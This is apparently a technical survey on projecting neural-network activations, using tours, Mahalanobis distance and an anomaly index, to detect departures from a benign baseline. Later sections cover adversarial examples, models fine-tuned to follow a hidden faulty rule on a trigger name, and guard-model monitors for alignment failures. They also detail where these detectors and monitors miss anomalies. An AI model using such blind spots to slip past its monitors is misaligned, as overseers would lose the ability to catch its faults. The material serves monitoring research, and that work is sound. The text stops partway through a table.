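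The experiment closest to detecting an attack used adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Li and colleagues gradually altered 89 images of the digit 8 until the network classified them all as 0. In the softmax layer, the altered images moved from the corner for 8 to the corner for 0. Those that passed near the centre of the space on the way tended to be noisier. By the end, the altered images were indistinguishable from real 0s in this layer.

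Just before softmax, the false 0s were clearly distinct from real 0s. They lay closer to the boundary between the two classes and formed a separate plane. Softmax hides this because it compresses large differences in the raw scores. With two classes, a lead of 5 becomes a probability of 99.3% and a lead of 10 becomes 99.995%, so images with these leads end up at practically the same point. A researcher who compared only the final probabilities with a baseline would have missed the departure.

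Layers are also difficult to compare because a layer may rotate the data without changing their shape. If a layer flips the sign of both its inputs, an animation that keeps the same view for the next layer shows every point moving through the centre to the other side, although the distances between points haven't changed. Li and colleagues used the fact that any linear layer is a rotation, then a stretch along each axis, then another rotation. A grand tour rotates the data anyway, so they absorbed both rotations into the view and displayed only the stretching. Using this method on 500 clothing images, they traced the separation of shoes from other clothes back to layer 5.

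### The case for linear views over t-SNE and UMAP

Most pictures of activations come from t-SNE or UMAP, which arrange points on a page so that neighbours in the full space stay neighbours. Li and colleagues argued that these pictures are a poor way to follow change, because each point's position depends on all the points together. When the network learned the digit 1, only the 1s changed significantly, but every part of the t-SNE and UMAP plots moved. The plots also differed considerably between epochs 30, 31 and 32, when the network had already begun to stabilise. In a linear view, if one activation moves by δ, its point on the screen moves by Aᵀδ, which is never longer than δ, and no other point moves, so a small change in the data cannot cause a large change in the picture.

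Linear views preserve proportions as well. If the network gives an image a 50% probability for each of two classes, its point lies exactly halfway between their corners. For sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, the points followed the edges of a triangle, so the network usually divided its probability between two kinds of shoe. For pullovers, coats and shirts, points also filled the middle, which indicates confusion among all three. The UMAP plot isolated the three kinds of shoe but did not show the difference between these two patterns, and t-SNE separated the shoes into clusters that hid the confusion.

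The argument is incomplete because the screen shows only the part of δ that lies in the viewing plane. An activation can move far at right angles to the plane without its point on the screen moving. Touring through many views reduces this problem but becomes less effective as dimensions are added. Li and colleagues also conceded that UMAP and t-SNE make better use of two dimensions for finding clusters.

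A comparison by Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, seems at first to favour nonlinear methods. They applied three attacks to 9,276 images that a CIFAR-10 classifier had classified correctly. They then reduced the activations of the classifier's 512-dimensional second-to-last layer to static plots, fitting each method either to normal and adversarial images together or to the normal images alone. For each adversarial image, they found the nearest normal image in the plot and checked whether it belonged to the class the network predicted for the adversarial image. The table gives the percentage of matches.

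| Method | Fitted to | One-step attack | Ten-step attack | Smallest-change attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | Both | 86.2 | 99.5 | 34.7 |
| t-SNE | Both | 85.5 | 99.5 | 21.4 |
| Principal components | Both | 29.0 | 40.6 | 19.7 |
| UMAP with a trained network | Normal only | 81.9 | 97.7 | 26.3 |
| Principal components | Normal only | 28.9 | 37.7 | 20.6 |
| UMAP | Normal only | 15.9 | 13.8 | 12.0 |

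A plot of two principal components is only one of the many linear views in a tour, and ten classes have little room to separate in it. The scores are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a single linear plot than against touring.

A comparison with a baseline calls for fitting the map to normal images alone, so that the new sample has no influence on it. Fitted this way, ordinary UMAP did little better than guessing among ten classes. The version that trains a neural network to do the mapping kept most of its accuracy, so not every nonlinear method fails here.

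A plot also scores well if it places a false ship among the real ships, which is the opposite of what someone looking for a departure wants. Any difference between the false and real ships, like the one the false 0s showed before softmax, has no effect on the score.

The software in *Casting Multiple Shadows* (Lee, Laa and Cook, 2020) shows a tour next to a t-SNE plot and links them, so that selecting a cluster in one highlights the same points in the other. If the points of a tight t-SNE cluster are scattered in the tour, the t-SNE plot shows them closer together than they are in the data.

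*dtour* (2026), a tour program that runs in a web browser, reports a check of this kind on 276,000 cells from a developing mouse brain. Cells of one type stayed in a single cluster throughout a tour of the first eight principal components, while UMAP had split them into two distant groups. UMAP also separated blood cells from the rest, but the tour showed no comparable gap. The paper concludes that any structure missing from the tour must come from UMAP. That conclusion is too strong, because the tour moved through the components two at a time and could have missed a gap along a combination of many components.

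### Larger networks and planned routes

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, studied deeper networks and their intermediate layers, using 15 layers of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and 16 blocks of a ResNet50 trained on Fashion-MNIST. They planned the tour routes in advance and did not use a projection index to steer them, despite the word "guided" in the title.

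For each class, they took the direction in which that class's activations varied most, which gave ten vectors per layer. Each stop on a planned tour showed the plane spanned by two of these vectors. For instance, a tour of vehicles went from airplanes and trucks to cars and trucks, then to cars and ships, and finally to airplanes and ships. For comparison, they ran a tour through random planes.

In layer 56 of the VGG network, the random tour showed ten comet-shaped groups pointing away from a common core, but little about how the groups lay relative to one another. The planned tour showed the truck and plane groups at right angles to each other, and the truck group bending towards the car group. Hoyt and Owen judged the planned tours clearer in both networks, but they had no other viewers and used no measure of success.

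The random tour had an advantage because it drew its planes from the ten-dimensional space that the class vectors span. Random planes in the full layer would probably have shown even less. The class vectors also require labels. A researcher who suspects an unknown departure can label activations as baseline or new, but has no labels for the kinds of input within the new sample, and those kinds may be what matters.

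Like Li and colleagues, Hoyt and Owen compared training images with test images. In later layers of the VGG network, the two sets differed in how far the comets' tails overlapped near the core. The effect was weaker in ResNet50, which they took as a sign that VGG had overfitted more.

Their class vectors were also useful without animation. Sorting the images of a class along its vector put bags with a handle standing clear above them at one end and bags with no strap or a close-fitting one at the other. It also separated flat sandals from high-heeled ones, which the t-SNE plots had not clearly done. In both classes, the two groups were distinct in the intermediate layers and less so near the output, presumably because telling them apart did not reduce the training loss. A similar departure from a reference distribution could therefore be visible in the intermediate layers and nearly gone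 by the output.

When Li and Scheidegger turned to large image classifiers in 2021, they gave up the purely linear approach that Li and colleagues had defended a year earlier. A layer of GoogLeNet can have hundreds of thousands of numbers per image. Principal component analysis might need a great many components to cover most of the variance, and the graphics hardware could animate only a limited number of dimensions smoothly. Li and Scheidegger therefore averaged neighbouring values to leave tens of thousands of dimensions, used UMAP to reduce those to 15, and ran a grand tour of the result. In one layer, UMAP's own error measure fell sharply between two and four dimensions and levelled off after eight, so a two-dimensional plot would have lost a good deal of information.

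With 50,000 images, their tour showed a cluster of human faces in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, although few of the training labels concerned people. Photographs of dogs with their owners started near the people and moved toward the other dogs in later layers. These are clear findings about what the network represents, but the tour no longer shows changes in the activations in proportion, because its views are true projections of a 15-dimensional map that UMAP made by arranging all the points jointly. Some of the distance between a group and the baseline in such a tour may therefore come from UMAP.

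### Current software, and language models

The number of points is no longer much of an obstacle to using tours. On a laptop with an Apple M1 Max chip, *dtour* shows at least 60 frames a second with up to 5 million points, and 25 with 20 million. It also avoids the abrupt changes of direction that occur at each stop when a tour takes the shortest route between projections. It draws a smooth curve through the entries of successive projection matrices, then makes the columns perpendicular and of length 1 again, so each frame is still a true projection. It uses the principal angles only to keep the speed constant. The viewer can move along a planned route with a slider, switch to a grand tour, or drag the axes by hand.

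The number of dimensions has hardly grown. The examples in *dtour* are the eight principal components of the brain cells, nine protein measurements on immune cells, and stacks of two-dimensional maps. One stack involves language models. Four models each turned 3 million scientific abstracts into vectors, one per abstract, and UMAP reduced each model's vectors to a two-dimensional map. Moving between the maps revealed about 1,200 papers that formed a compact cluster in one model's map but were spread out in the other three. Most were about physics teaching, and the model seems to have grouped them by writing style. Only the stops in this kind of tour can be interpreted, because the frames between them blend unrelated maps. The example also uses the models' final outputs and has no baseline.

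A search of arXiv found no tours of language-model activations from 2025 or 2026. Visual tools for these models have taken other approaches. *MicroLens* (2026), for example, displays the residual stream of a Gemma model as a grid of layers and tokens. It translates the vector in each cell into words, traces it back to earlier tokens, and lets the user edit it and rerun the model. This helps explain what a single vector contributes, whereas a tour shows how thousands of vectors are distributed.

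A tour of a language model's residual stream would first have to reduce thousands of dimensions to perhaps ten or fifteen, and that step determines which departures can appear. Lee and colleagues suggest the usual practice of touring the leading principal components, but that would hide any departure confined to the smaller ones. The other tools needed already exist. GGobi's *Tour Methods for Multivariate Data Visualisation*, the manual for the tourr package, lists anomaly_index, a function that steers a guided tour towards the best view of points outside a given ellipsoid.

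## How is a new sample compared with a Gaussian fitted to the baseline?

Calvi and colleagues compare all the liver tests at once with a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, whereas a standard laboratory report lists each test beside its own normal range. Their guided tour shows the new sample with an ellipse that marks the normal range in the current view.

### The ellipsoid and its shadow

In p dimensions, the normal range is an ellipsoid. It contains every point whose Mahalanobis distance from μ is at most a cut-off c:

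(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ c²

Let P be the p × 2 matrix whose columns are the two directions of a view. Calvi and colleagues prove that the ellipsoid projects onto an ellipse with centre Pᵀμ and matrix PᵀΣP:

(y − Pᵀμ)ᵀ (PᵀΣP)⁻¹ (y − Pᵀμ) ≤ c²

Every point of the ellipsoid has the form μ + cΣ^(1/2)u, where u is a vector of length at most 1. Projecting it gives Pᵀμ + cPᵀΣ^(1/2)u. A matrix B maps the unit ball to an ellipse with matrix BBᵀ, and here B = PᵀΣ^(1/2), so BBᵀ = PᵀΣP. This is also the covariance of the projected Gaussian, so the computer can draw the correct ellipse in every frame from one small matrix product.

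The ellipse is the ellipsoid's shadow, and this shadow is larger than a slice through the ellipsoid's centre. For the four-point baseline introduced earlier, where Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the shadow of the c = 1 ellipse on the first axis extends 2.2 either side of the mean, while a slice along that axis extends only 1.3. Projecting Σ⁻¹ instead of Σ gives the slice, so the plot shows too many points outside the normal range.

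Any point outside the shadow is outside the ellipsoid, but a point inside the shadow may still be outside the ellipsoid. The shadow also contains a larger share of ordinary points than the ellipsoid does. In 16 dimensions, an ellipsoid with c² = 28.8 contains 97.5% of a Gaussian. In a two-dimensional view, the ellipse with the same c² contains all but about one point in two million, so ordinary points fill only its middle.

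### Which points count

The anomaly index uses only the new points outside the ellipsoid. The computer finds them from their full p-dimensional distances and puts them in a set W. The score of a view is then the sum of their squared Mahalanobis distances within the view:

I(P) = Σ over i in W of (xᵢ − μ)ᵀ P (PᵀΣP)⁻¹ Pᵀ (xᵢ − μ)

The index squares each distance, so one point at a distance of 10 counts as much as four points at a distance of 5, and a single extreme activation can dominate the choice of view. The source code of *Anomaly index* in the tourr package averages the squared distances instead of summing them. Both versions are highest at the same view as long as W stays the same.

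The cut-off needs to grow with the number of dimensions. A common choice for c² is the 97.5th percentile of squared distances for Gaussian data (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, 2022). This value is 7.4 in two dimensions and 28.8 in sixteen. The documentation for *guided_anomaly_tour*, the tourr function that runs the tour, gives a default cut-off of 3. About 1% of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies more than 3 standard deviations from its mean, compared with about 91% of a 16-dimensional one. In thousands of dimensions, a slight misfit of the reference can put nearly all the points outside the ellipsoid, or nearly none. Heavy tails in the baseline also put ordinary points into W.

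The software is fairly new. GGobi's change log for tourr dates the index to April 2024, with the remark that it "may still need more work". Up to May 2026, the log lists only one later change to this tour, a random starting view.

### Liver tests and Vienna summers

Calvi and colleagues' simulated liver data include an ageing patient with two enzymes that moved in opposite directions and a group of women whose values lay to one side of the normal range. The index can respond to both because it measures distances from μ.

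Calvi and colleagues' second example uses real weather data that Mayrhofer and Filzmoser assembled from the Hohe Warte station in Vienna. Each of the 68 points is one summer between 1955 and 2022, with 16 variables averaged over June, July and August, including temperature, rainfall and hours of sunshine. Twenty summers lay outside the cut-off of 60. That number makes sense only as a squared distance, which corresponds to about 7.7 standard deviations.

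If μ and Σ were known exactly, a summer drawn from the Gaussian would exceed that cut-off about one time in two million. Twenty out of 68 is far too many for chance alone, but not all of the excess is evidence of unusual weather. The covariance matrix of 16 variables has 136 distinct entries, and 68 summers is a small sample for estimating them. Estimation errors can make some directions look less variable than they are, which inflates the distances.

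Calvi and colleagues sorted the twenty summers into five clusters. The best overall view did not separate the cluster of 1962 and 1996 from the others, even though both summers were more than 7.7 standard deviations from the mean in 16 dimensions. The algebra of the index explains how a view can hide such a large distance.

### The best plane without a search

The tourr function searches for the best plane in small steps, as in ordinary projection pursuit. For a fixed set W, a short derivation shows that we can calculate it directly.

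Each term of the index is a single number. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so a single number is its own trace. Moving the first factor of a matrix product to the end leaves the trace unchanged. Rearranging each term in this way and adding them gives

I(P) = tr[(PᵀΣP)⁻¹ PᵀSP], where S = Σ over i in W of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The matrix S is the scatter of the selected points about the baseline mean. The index depends on the new sample only through S.

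Now replace P by PR, where R is any invertible 2 × 2 matrix. The product inside the trace becomes R⁻¹(PᵀΣP)⁻¹PᵀSPR, which has the same trace. The index therefore depends only on the plane and not on which axes the computer uses within it. This leaves us free to choose axes for which Q = Σ^(1/2)P has perpendicular columns of length 1. Then PᵀΣP is the identity matrix and the index becomes

I = tr(QᵀMQ), where M = Σ^(−1/2) S Σ^(−1/2)

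M is the scatter of the selected points after whitening with the baseline. Principal component analysis solves the same problem, except that here deviations are measured from μ instead of from the selected points' own mean. The maximum is λ₁ + λ₂, the sum of the two largest eigenvalues of M, and the matching eigenvectors q₁ and q₂ are the columns of Q. In the original coordinates, Σ^(−1/2)q₁ and Σ^(−1/2)q₂ span the best plane. These two vectors are usually not perpendicular, so the software has to make them perpendicular before drawing the view. This changes neither the plane nor the score.

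Ferrandi, Hochstenbach and Oliveira (2024), in *A subspace method for large-scale trace ratio problems*, state this result for any number of directions. They contrast it with a similar-looking index, tr(PᵀSP)/tr(PᵀΣP), which generally has no closed-form solution and needs iteration. The shortcut would also fail for an index that added unsquared distances or chose new points in every view.

An exact solution matters more as dimensions are added. Suppose all the selected points have moved along one whitened direction. A direction at angle θ from it gets cos²θ of the full score. This falls more slowly than the cos⁴θ of excess kurtosis, but a random direction in 4,096 dimensions still gets only 1/4,096 of the full score on average, and by default the tourr search stops after 25 failed attempts to improve. The closed form gives the best plane directly, so the tour doesn't have to search for it.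 The tour can start from a familiar view, such as the first two principal components of the baseline, and turn smoothly to the best plane while the ellipse changes with the view.

### How the best plane can hide a large departure

Suppose six selected points in three whitened dimensions all lie 5 standard deviations from the mean, with three on the first axis, two on the second and one on the third. The eigenvalues of M are 75, 50 and 25, so the best plane contains the first two axes and scores 125. In that plane, the point on the third axis appears exactly at the centre of the ellipse. The same can happen to two summers when eighteen others account for most of the scatter.

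The eigenvalues add up to the total squared distance of the selected points in all p dimensions, which is 150 here, so the plane shows 83% of it. A researcher could print this percentage beside the plot and, if it is low, also look at the plane of the third and fourth eigenvectors.

If W contains only two points, M has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so the best plane displays 100% and both points appear at their full distances. A separate view of 1962 and 1996 therefore puts both summers outside the ellipse if the ellipse uses the same cut-off.

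A typical draw from a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions lies about 64 standard deviations from the mean. For any two such draws, some plane through the mean shows both at that distance. A view fitted to a handful of activations is therefore not evidence that they are unusual, even if it shows them far from the mean.

### The same calculation without a baseline

*Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher discriminant subspace* (Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues, 2024) studies a method closely related to the closed form. Invariant coordinate selection also compares two matrices that describe the spread of data, but both usually come from the same sample. A common pair is the ordinary covariance and a version that gives distant points more weight. When the sample is a mixture of clusters with the same elliptical shape, the directions in which the two matrices differ are generally those that separate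 the clusters.

For two Gaussian clusters, this method fails when the smaller cluster contains about 21% of the points, because the two matrices then agree in every direction. The excess kurtosis of two clusters is also 0 at this split.

Comparing with a baseline removes this blind spot. Suppose a fraction q of the new sample moves by D standard deviations in one direction and the rest stays as it was. If we use the whole new sample and divide S by the number of points, the largest eigenvalue of M is about 1 + qD², and the others are about 1. With q = 0.21 and D = 5, the largest is about 6.25. It increases with q, so no split between moved and unmoved points hides the shift.

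A researcher who uses the whole sample can also detect a narrower spread, which any threshold on distance misses. If the standard deviation in one direction falls to 0.3 of its baseline value, the matching eigenvalue falls to 0.09, so the researcher should check the smallest eigenvalues as well as the largest.

### The best direction for a shift in the mean

Suppose that every activation moves by the same vector δ and the covariance stays the same. Along a direction a, the mean moves by aᵀδ and the baseline has standard deviation √(aᵀΣa). The shift in standard deviations is therefore

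aᵀδ / √(aᵀΣa)

After whitening, the shift vector is Σ^(−1/2)δ, and the best direction points straight along it. In the original coordinates, this direction is

a ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

and the shift along it is D = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the full Mahalanobis length of δ. No other direction shows a larger shift. This is the linear discriminant that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936 for separating two groups with the same covariance.

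In this example, two variables each have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the same covariance Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use in their illustrations. For each of four shifts, the table gives the best direction and the size of the shift along it.

| Shift δ | Best direction | Shift along it, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | 3.16 |
| (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.05 |
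| (1, 0) | (0.78, −0.62) | 1.67 |
| (2, 1) | (0.89, −0.45) | 2.24 |

The shifts (1, 1) and (1, −1) both move each variable by one standard deviation, and both have an ordinary length of 1.41. Because the variables normally rise together, the baseline has a standard deviation of 1.34 along the rising diagonal and only 0.45 along the falling one. Dividing 1.41 by these standard deviations gives 1.05 for (1, 1) and 3.16 for (1, −1).

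With the shift (1, 0), the best direction gives the second variable a weight of −0.62 although that variable has not moved. The second variable helps predict the ordinary fluctuations of the first, and subtracting them makes the shift clearer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which one channel records a signal plus a disturbance and another records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the second channel has a weight of −1 although it contains no signal.

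Large weights in Σ⁻¹δ therefore do not show which variables changed. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes an earlier remedy, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance. Here that gives δ. A researcher can use Σ⁻¹δ to separate new activations from the baseline, and δ to describe how the average activation changed.

The anomaly index finds the same direction when the departure is purely a shift in the mean. Without selection, M has one large eigenvalue, with its eigenvector along Σ^(−1/2)δ, and the others differ only by chance. A plane has two axes, so the computer also picks the remaining direction that varies most in the sample. Any pattern along that second axis may be noise, and a plot of the first direction alone would be enough.

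### When the covariance has no inverse

Both Σ⁻¹δ and the closed form need the inverse of Σ, which does not exist when the baseline has fewer points than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, met this problem with the activations of three language models. They added a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance:

a ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Their Σ was the average covariance within two labelled classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and δ was the difference between the class means. When λ is very large, the direction equals δ and the covariance has no effect. As λ falls towards 0, directions with little variation gain weight. If Σ has no inverse, the limit is the part of δ along which the examples used to estimate Σ do not vary within either class. This direction separates those examples perfectly, but new activations may well vary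 along it.

The right size of λ depends on the model. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so Sadeghi and Becker expressed λ as a multiple of this average. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) uses a similar parameter in an eigenvalue problem that compares a target sample with a background sample. The parameter mixes the background covariance with the identity matrix. At one extreme the method uses the full background covariance, as the closed form does, and at the other it is ordinary principal component analysis of the target. For the anomaly index, a researcher would need to replace Σ with Σ + λI throughout, including for the ellipse, so that the picture matches the score.

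The choice between δ and Σ⁻¹δ also depends on what the direction is for. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compares a model's activations on true and false statements. Its mean-difference direction classified statements about as accurately as other trained classifiers and had more effect on the model's outputs. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the two extremes for detecting a concept and for steering, which means adding the direction to the activations as the model runs. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either δ itself or closer to δ than the best direction for detection. A departure found along Σ⁻¹δ may therefore be real even if steering along that direction has no effect.

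### What a direction adds to a distance

In many dimensions, a large shift in one direction can be hard to detect from the Mahalanobis distance because of ordinary variation in all the others. For a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 91. A shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction adds only 25 to that average. Along that direction, the same activation is 5 standard deviations from the baseline mean, but the researcher first has to find the direction, which takes many activations that share the shift.

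Distance alone also cannot distinguish between kinds of departure, such as a change of language and a backdoor trigger. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser address this problem by dividing the squared distance among the variables. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. In general, it requires a calculation for every subset of the variables, but for squared Mahalanobis distance they proved that the share of variable k is simply

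φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) × [Σ⁻¹(x − μ)]ₖ

In the example with correlation 0.8, a point at (1, 0) from the mean has shares of 2.78 and 0, so the variable that has not moved contributes nothing. A point at (2, 1) has shares of 6.67 and −1.67. The second share is negative because a high value of the first variable normally comes with a high value of the second, so the rise in the second makes the point less unusual.

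These shares are easy to read when the variables have names, but a list of shares for 4,096 unnamed coordinates would be much less helpful. For the summer of 2021 in Vienna, the method highlighted the average minimum temperature and the total rainfall. A variant that compared each variable with the value predicted from the others also highlighted hours of sunshine and the number of clear days.

Splitting the same squared distance along the eigenvectors of M suits activations better. After whitening, a point's squared coordinates along all p eigenvectors add up to d². Points that depart from the baseline in the same way have large coordinates along the same few eigenvectors, so the researcher can sort the prompts by those coordinates and read them.

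### Sorting departures before looking for a view

If half of the new activations shift by δ and half by −δ, the shifts cancel out in the mean and the linear discriminant can't detect them. The anomaly index avoids this because it squares the distances, and the two groups appear on opposite sides of the ellipse.

Groups that move in unrelated directions are harder to show, because five clusters can have five separate directions Σ⁻¹δⱼ, one for each shift δⱼ, and a view has room for only two. If the five clusters are equally large, equally far from the mean and at right angles after whitening, any plane shows on average at most two fifths of their squared distance from the mean. If they are unequal, the best plane mainly shows the large and distant ones. Sorting the points into clusters first and then finding a view for each cluster solves this, but requires several plots.

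The sorting should depend on the direction of a departure, not its size. One way is to whiten each selected point, divide it by its length, and group points that have small angles between them. *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra* (2025) uses a similar procedure in astronomy. For each of the most anomalous 1% of spectra, the paper takes a vector of weights explaining why the spectrum was anomalous and scales it to length 1. It then sorts the vectors into seven groups using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. Two groups consisted mainly of instrument and data-processing errors, two mixed such errors with physical signals, and three contained galaxies with real emission lines. A researcher could sort unusual activations in the same way and set aside clusters that come from prompt length or formatting.

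Angles become unreliable when the dimension p is large. Suppose two activations share a shift of 7 standard deviations and otherwise vary like the baseline. In 16 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them after whitening is about 49/(49 + 16) = 0.75, so they are clearly related. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about 49/(49 + 4,096) = 0.012, which is within the typical variation of 0.016 either side of 0 for unrelated activations.

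The researcher can reduce the noise by first projecting the whitened points onto the leading eigenvectors of M. If ten eigenvectors capture the shared shift, the cosine rises to about 49/(49 + 10) = 0.83. They capture the shift only if enough activations share it for it to stand out from chance variation in the other directions.

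## What have comparisons with a baseline found in language models?

Nobody appears to have published a guided tour that compares a language model's activations with a benign baseline, using the anomaly index of Calvi and colleagues or any other index. This is based on searches of arXiv and the web up to December 2026 for the anomaly index, guided and grand tours, and projection pursuit.

The evidence from language models is therefore indirect. It comes from researchers who measured distances from a Gaussian fitted to activations from benign inputs, subtracted one mean activation from another, or searched for non-Gaussian directions. Many of them report an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

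### Distances from ordinary text

In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance of an image classifier's activations to detect unusual and adversarial images. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) applied a similar method to a language model, RoBERTa. It fitted a Gaussian to activations from the second-to-last layer on 1,000 sentences of the British National Corpus, then used it to tell odd sentences from acceptable ones. A full covariance matrix worked better than one that ignored correlations, and a baseline of academic or spoken English gave worse results. The method needs no labelled anomalies, but it produces only a score.

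*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) avoids the Gaussian assumption. For each coordinate, it measures how extreme a new value is relative to the baseline's values, then searches for the subset of activations with the most extreme results. This shows where a departure is concentrated. But checking one coordinate at a time would miss an activation like B in the four-point example, whose coordinates were unusual only in combination.

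### Models with a second way of answering

EleutherAI, a research group that studies open language models, has run the most extensive tests. It fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. The baseline contained only prompts that named Alice, and the detector had to flag when the model was using the faulty rule. This tests mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual internal processing without assuming the cause.

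In the first version, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the detector used probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's answer from each layer. It fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and scored hard questions by their Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95. However, a detector could do well on this task just by detecting that "Alice" was missing from the prompt.

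Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder. They used 16 names for each character, and none of the names in the test appeared in the baseline. The baseline came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test from the hardest quarter. With activations from Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse, or no better, on every dataset except modular addition, so some of the earlier success had probably come from the names.

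They also tested Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROC values averaged over many detectors, fewer than half of which used raw activations. Others used features computed from the activations, or estimated how the model's answer would change if part of the network were altered.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, five datasets | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
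| City hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had not learned to treat the two characters differently on the hemispheres, implication and science tasks, so the low scores there are not failures of detection. It had learned to do so on the populations and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still did little better than guessing. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concluded that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

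More flexible descriptions of the baseline did not help much. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.741 on its own and 0.737 after a normalising flow, a network trained to turn activations into a simple known distribution. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list. Counting the directions that had never been active in the baseline also gave an average of 0.737. Johnston and colleagues found that the activation-based detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets and layers.

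### Why distance missed some of these departures

The distance between the two characters' mean activations explained much of the pattern. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

where Σ is the covariance of all the test activations and its trace is their total variance. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A simple model gives nearly the same thresholds. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, and Bob's activations all move by D in the same direction. When S is 0.01, D is about 6.4, and the two groups hardly overlap along that direction. But the shift adds about 41 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, less than half its usual standard deviation, so distance alone gives an AUROC of 0.62. When S is 0.1, D is about 20 and the AUROC of the distance is above 0.99.

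Real activations have unequal variances, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the activations may have shifted even if Mahalanobis distance scores poorly, and a search for directions might find the shift.

Plots from EleutherAI suggest that two-dimensional projections can be informative. At layer 16 of Mistral, the first principal component of the population data clearly separated Bob's questions from Alice's. The second separated the easy baseline questions from Alice's hard ones. Difficulty in this dataset depends on the city's population, which the second component may track. One plane therefore showed the anomaly (Bob's questions) and a harmless change (difficulty) along different axes. The researchers used labels to colour the points but not to choose the axes.

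The sentiment questions showed no such separation at layer 16. In a text experiment in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025), anomalous and normal samples also overlapped in a plot of two principal components, but they separated in a plot of learned local features. The paper concludes that simple linear projections cannot separate these samples, but a single principal-component plot tests only one plane.

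The smaller principal components also carried useful information in EleutherAI's tests. With scores combined across layers, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 on Mistral when it used all the components and 0.796 when it used only the largest. The later paper reports 0.816 for the full distance, apparently because it averaged over layers instead of combining their scores.

### The closest relative of the anomaly index

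One of EleutherAI's detectors resembles projection pursuit against a baseline. It whitens the test activations with the baseline's covariance and finds the direction in which the whitened activations vary most. Its score, called quantum entropy, is a compromise between the full Mahalanobis distance and the distance along that direction. The anomaly index also uses the leading directions of whitened data, but it includes only points outside the ellipsoid and measures their scatter around the baseline mean.

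Quantum entropy had the best average of the detectors on both models, 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Unlike plain Mahalanobis distance, it needs a whole test sample, but it doesn't need labels marking the anomalous inputs. The comparison favours looking for a direction, but anomalies were common in the test data. If only a few in a thousand inputs had been anomalous, they would have added little to the variance. The researchers used the direction only to compute a score, and did not report what the inputs at its far end had in common.

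The two methods treat harmless shifts differently. Suppose that in whitened coordinates every test question's activation shifts by 6 along the first axis because the question is hard, and half of them also shift by 4 along the second because the question names Bob. The test sample's covariance measures spread around its own mean, so the shared shift doesn't affect it. The variance is 1 along the first axis and 5 along the second, so the leading direction is the second axis, where the anomaly lies.

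The average squared distance from the baseline mean is 37 along the first axis and 9 along the second. If the anomaly index counts all the points, its leading direction would mainly show difficulty, but its leading plane would still contain both axes, much like the plot of the population data. A tour could therefore show the anomaly even though a harmless shift was larger, unless the new inputs also differed among themselves in some bigger way, such as their length.

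AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it only compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions. If difficulty moves both groups equally far from the baseline, the ranking can remain perfect, but a threshold chosen on easy questions might flag every hard one.

### Harmful conversations and harmless Swahili

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on 85,164 labelled conversations. They then fitted a Gaussian to each guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe conversation. They added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian to the guard model's score. They set a fixed threshold on the combined score so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 safe test conversations similar to the training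 data.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations that the monitors caught, with guard models built on Gemma 2 9B. The first row uses conversations like those in the training data, and the other rows use kinds of failure absent from that data.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
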